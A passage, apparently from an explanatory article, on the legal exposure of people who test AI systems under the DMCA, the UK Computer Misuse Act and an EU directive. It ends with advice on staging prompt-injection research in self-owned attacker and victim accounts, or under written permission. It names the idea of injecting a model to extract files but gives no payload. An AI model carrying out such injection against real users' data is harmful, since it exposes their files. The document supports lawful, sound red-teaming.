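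The DMCA has an exemption for good-faith security research, but in 2024 US copyright officials declined to add one for research into bias and similar problems in generative AI. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act as passed in 1990 has no general defence for security research. The EU directive's preamble says that the directive does not impose criminal liability for testing that an owner has mandated, but this does not cover testing without the owner's permission.

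People who build tools for others face some of the same risks. EFF, a US digital rights group that advises programmers, says that even developers who only help others use websites in new ways often ask it about the CFAA. This is partly why EFF welcomed the *Amazon* ruling.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by attacking models in their own accounts, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Someone studying injection can set up both the attacker's and the victim's accounts and fill the victim's with invented files. If the work requires a live system, researchers should get written permission that names the accounts, methods and dates, and should stop once they have extracted a harmless marker file.
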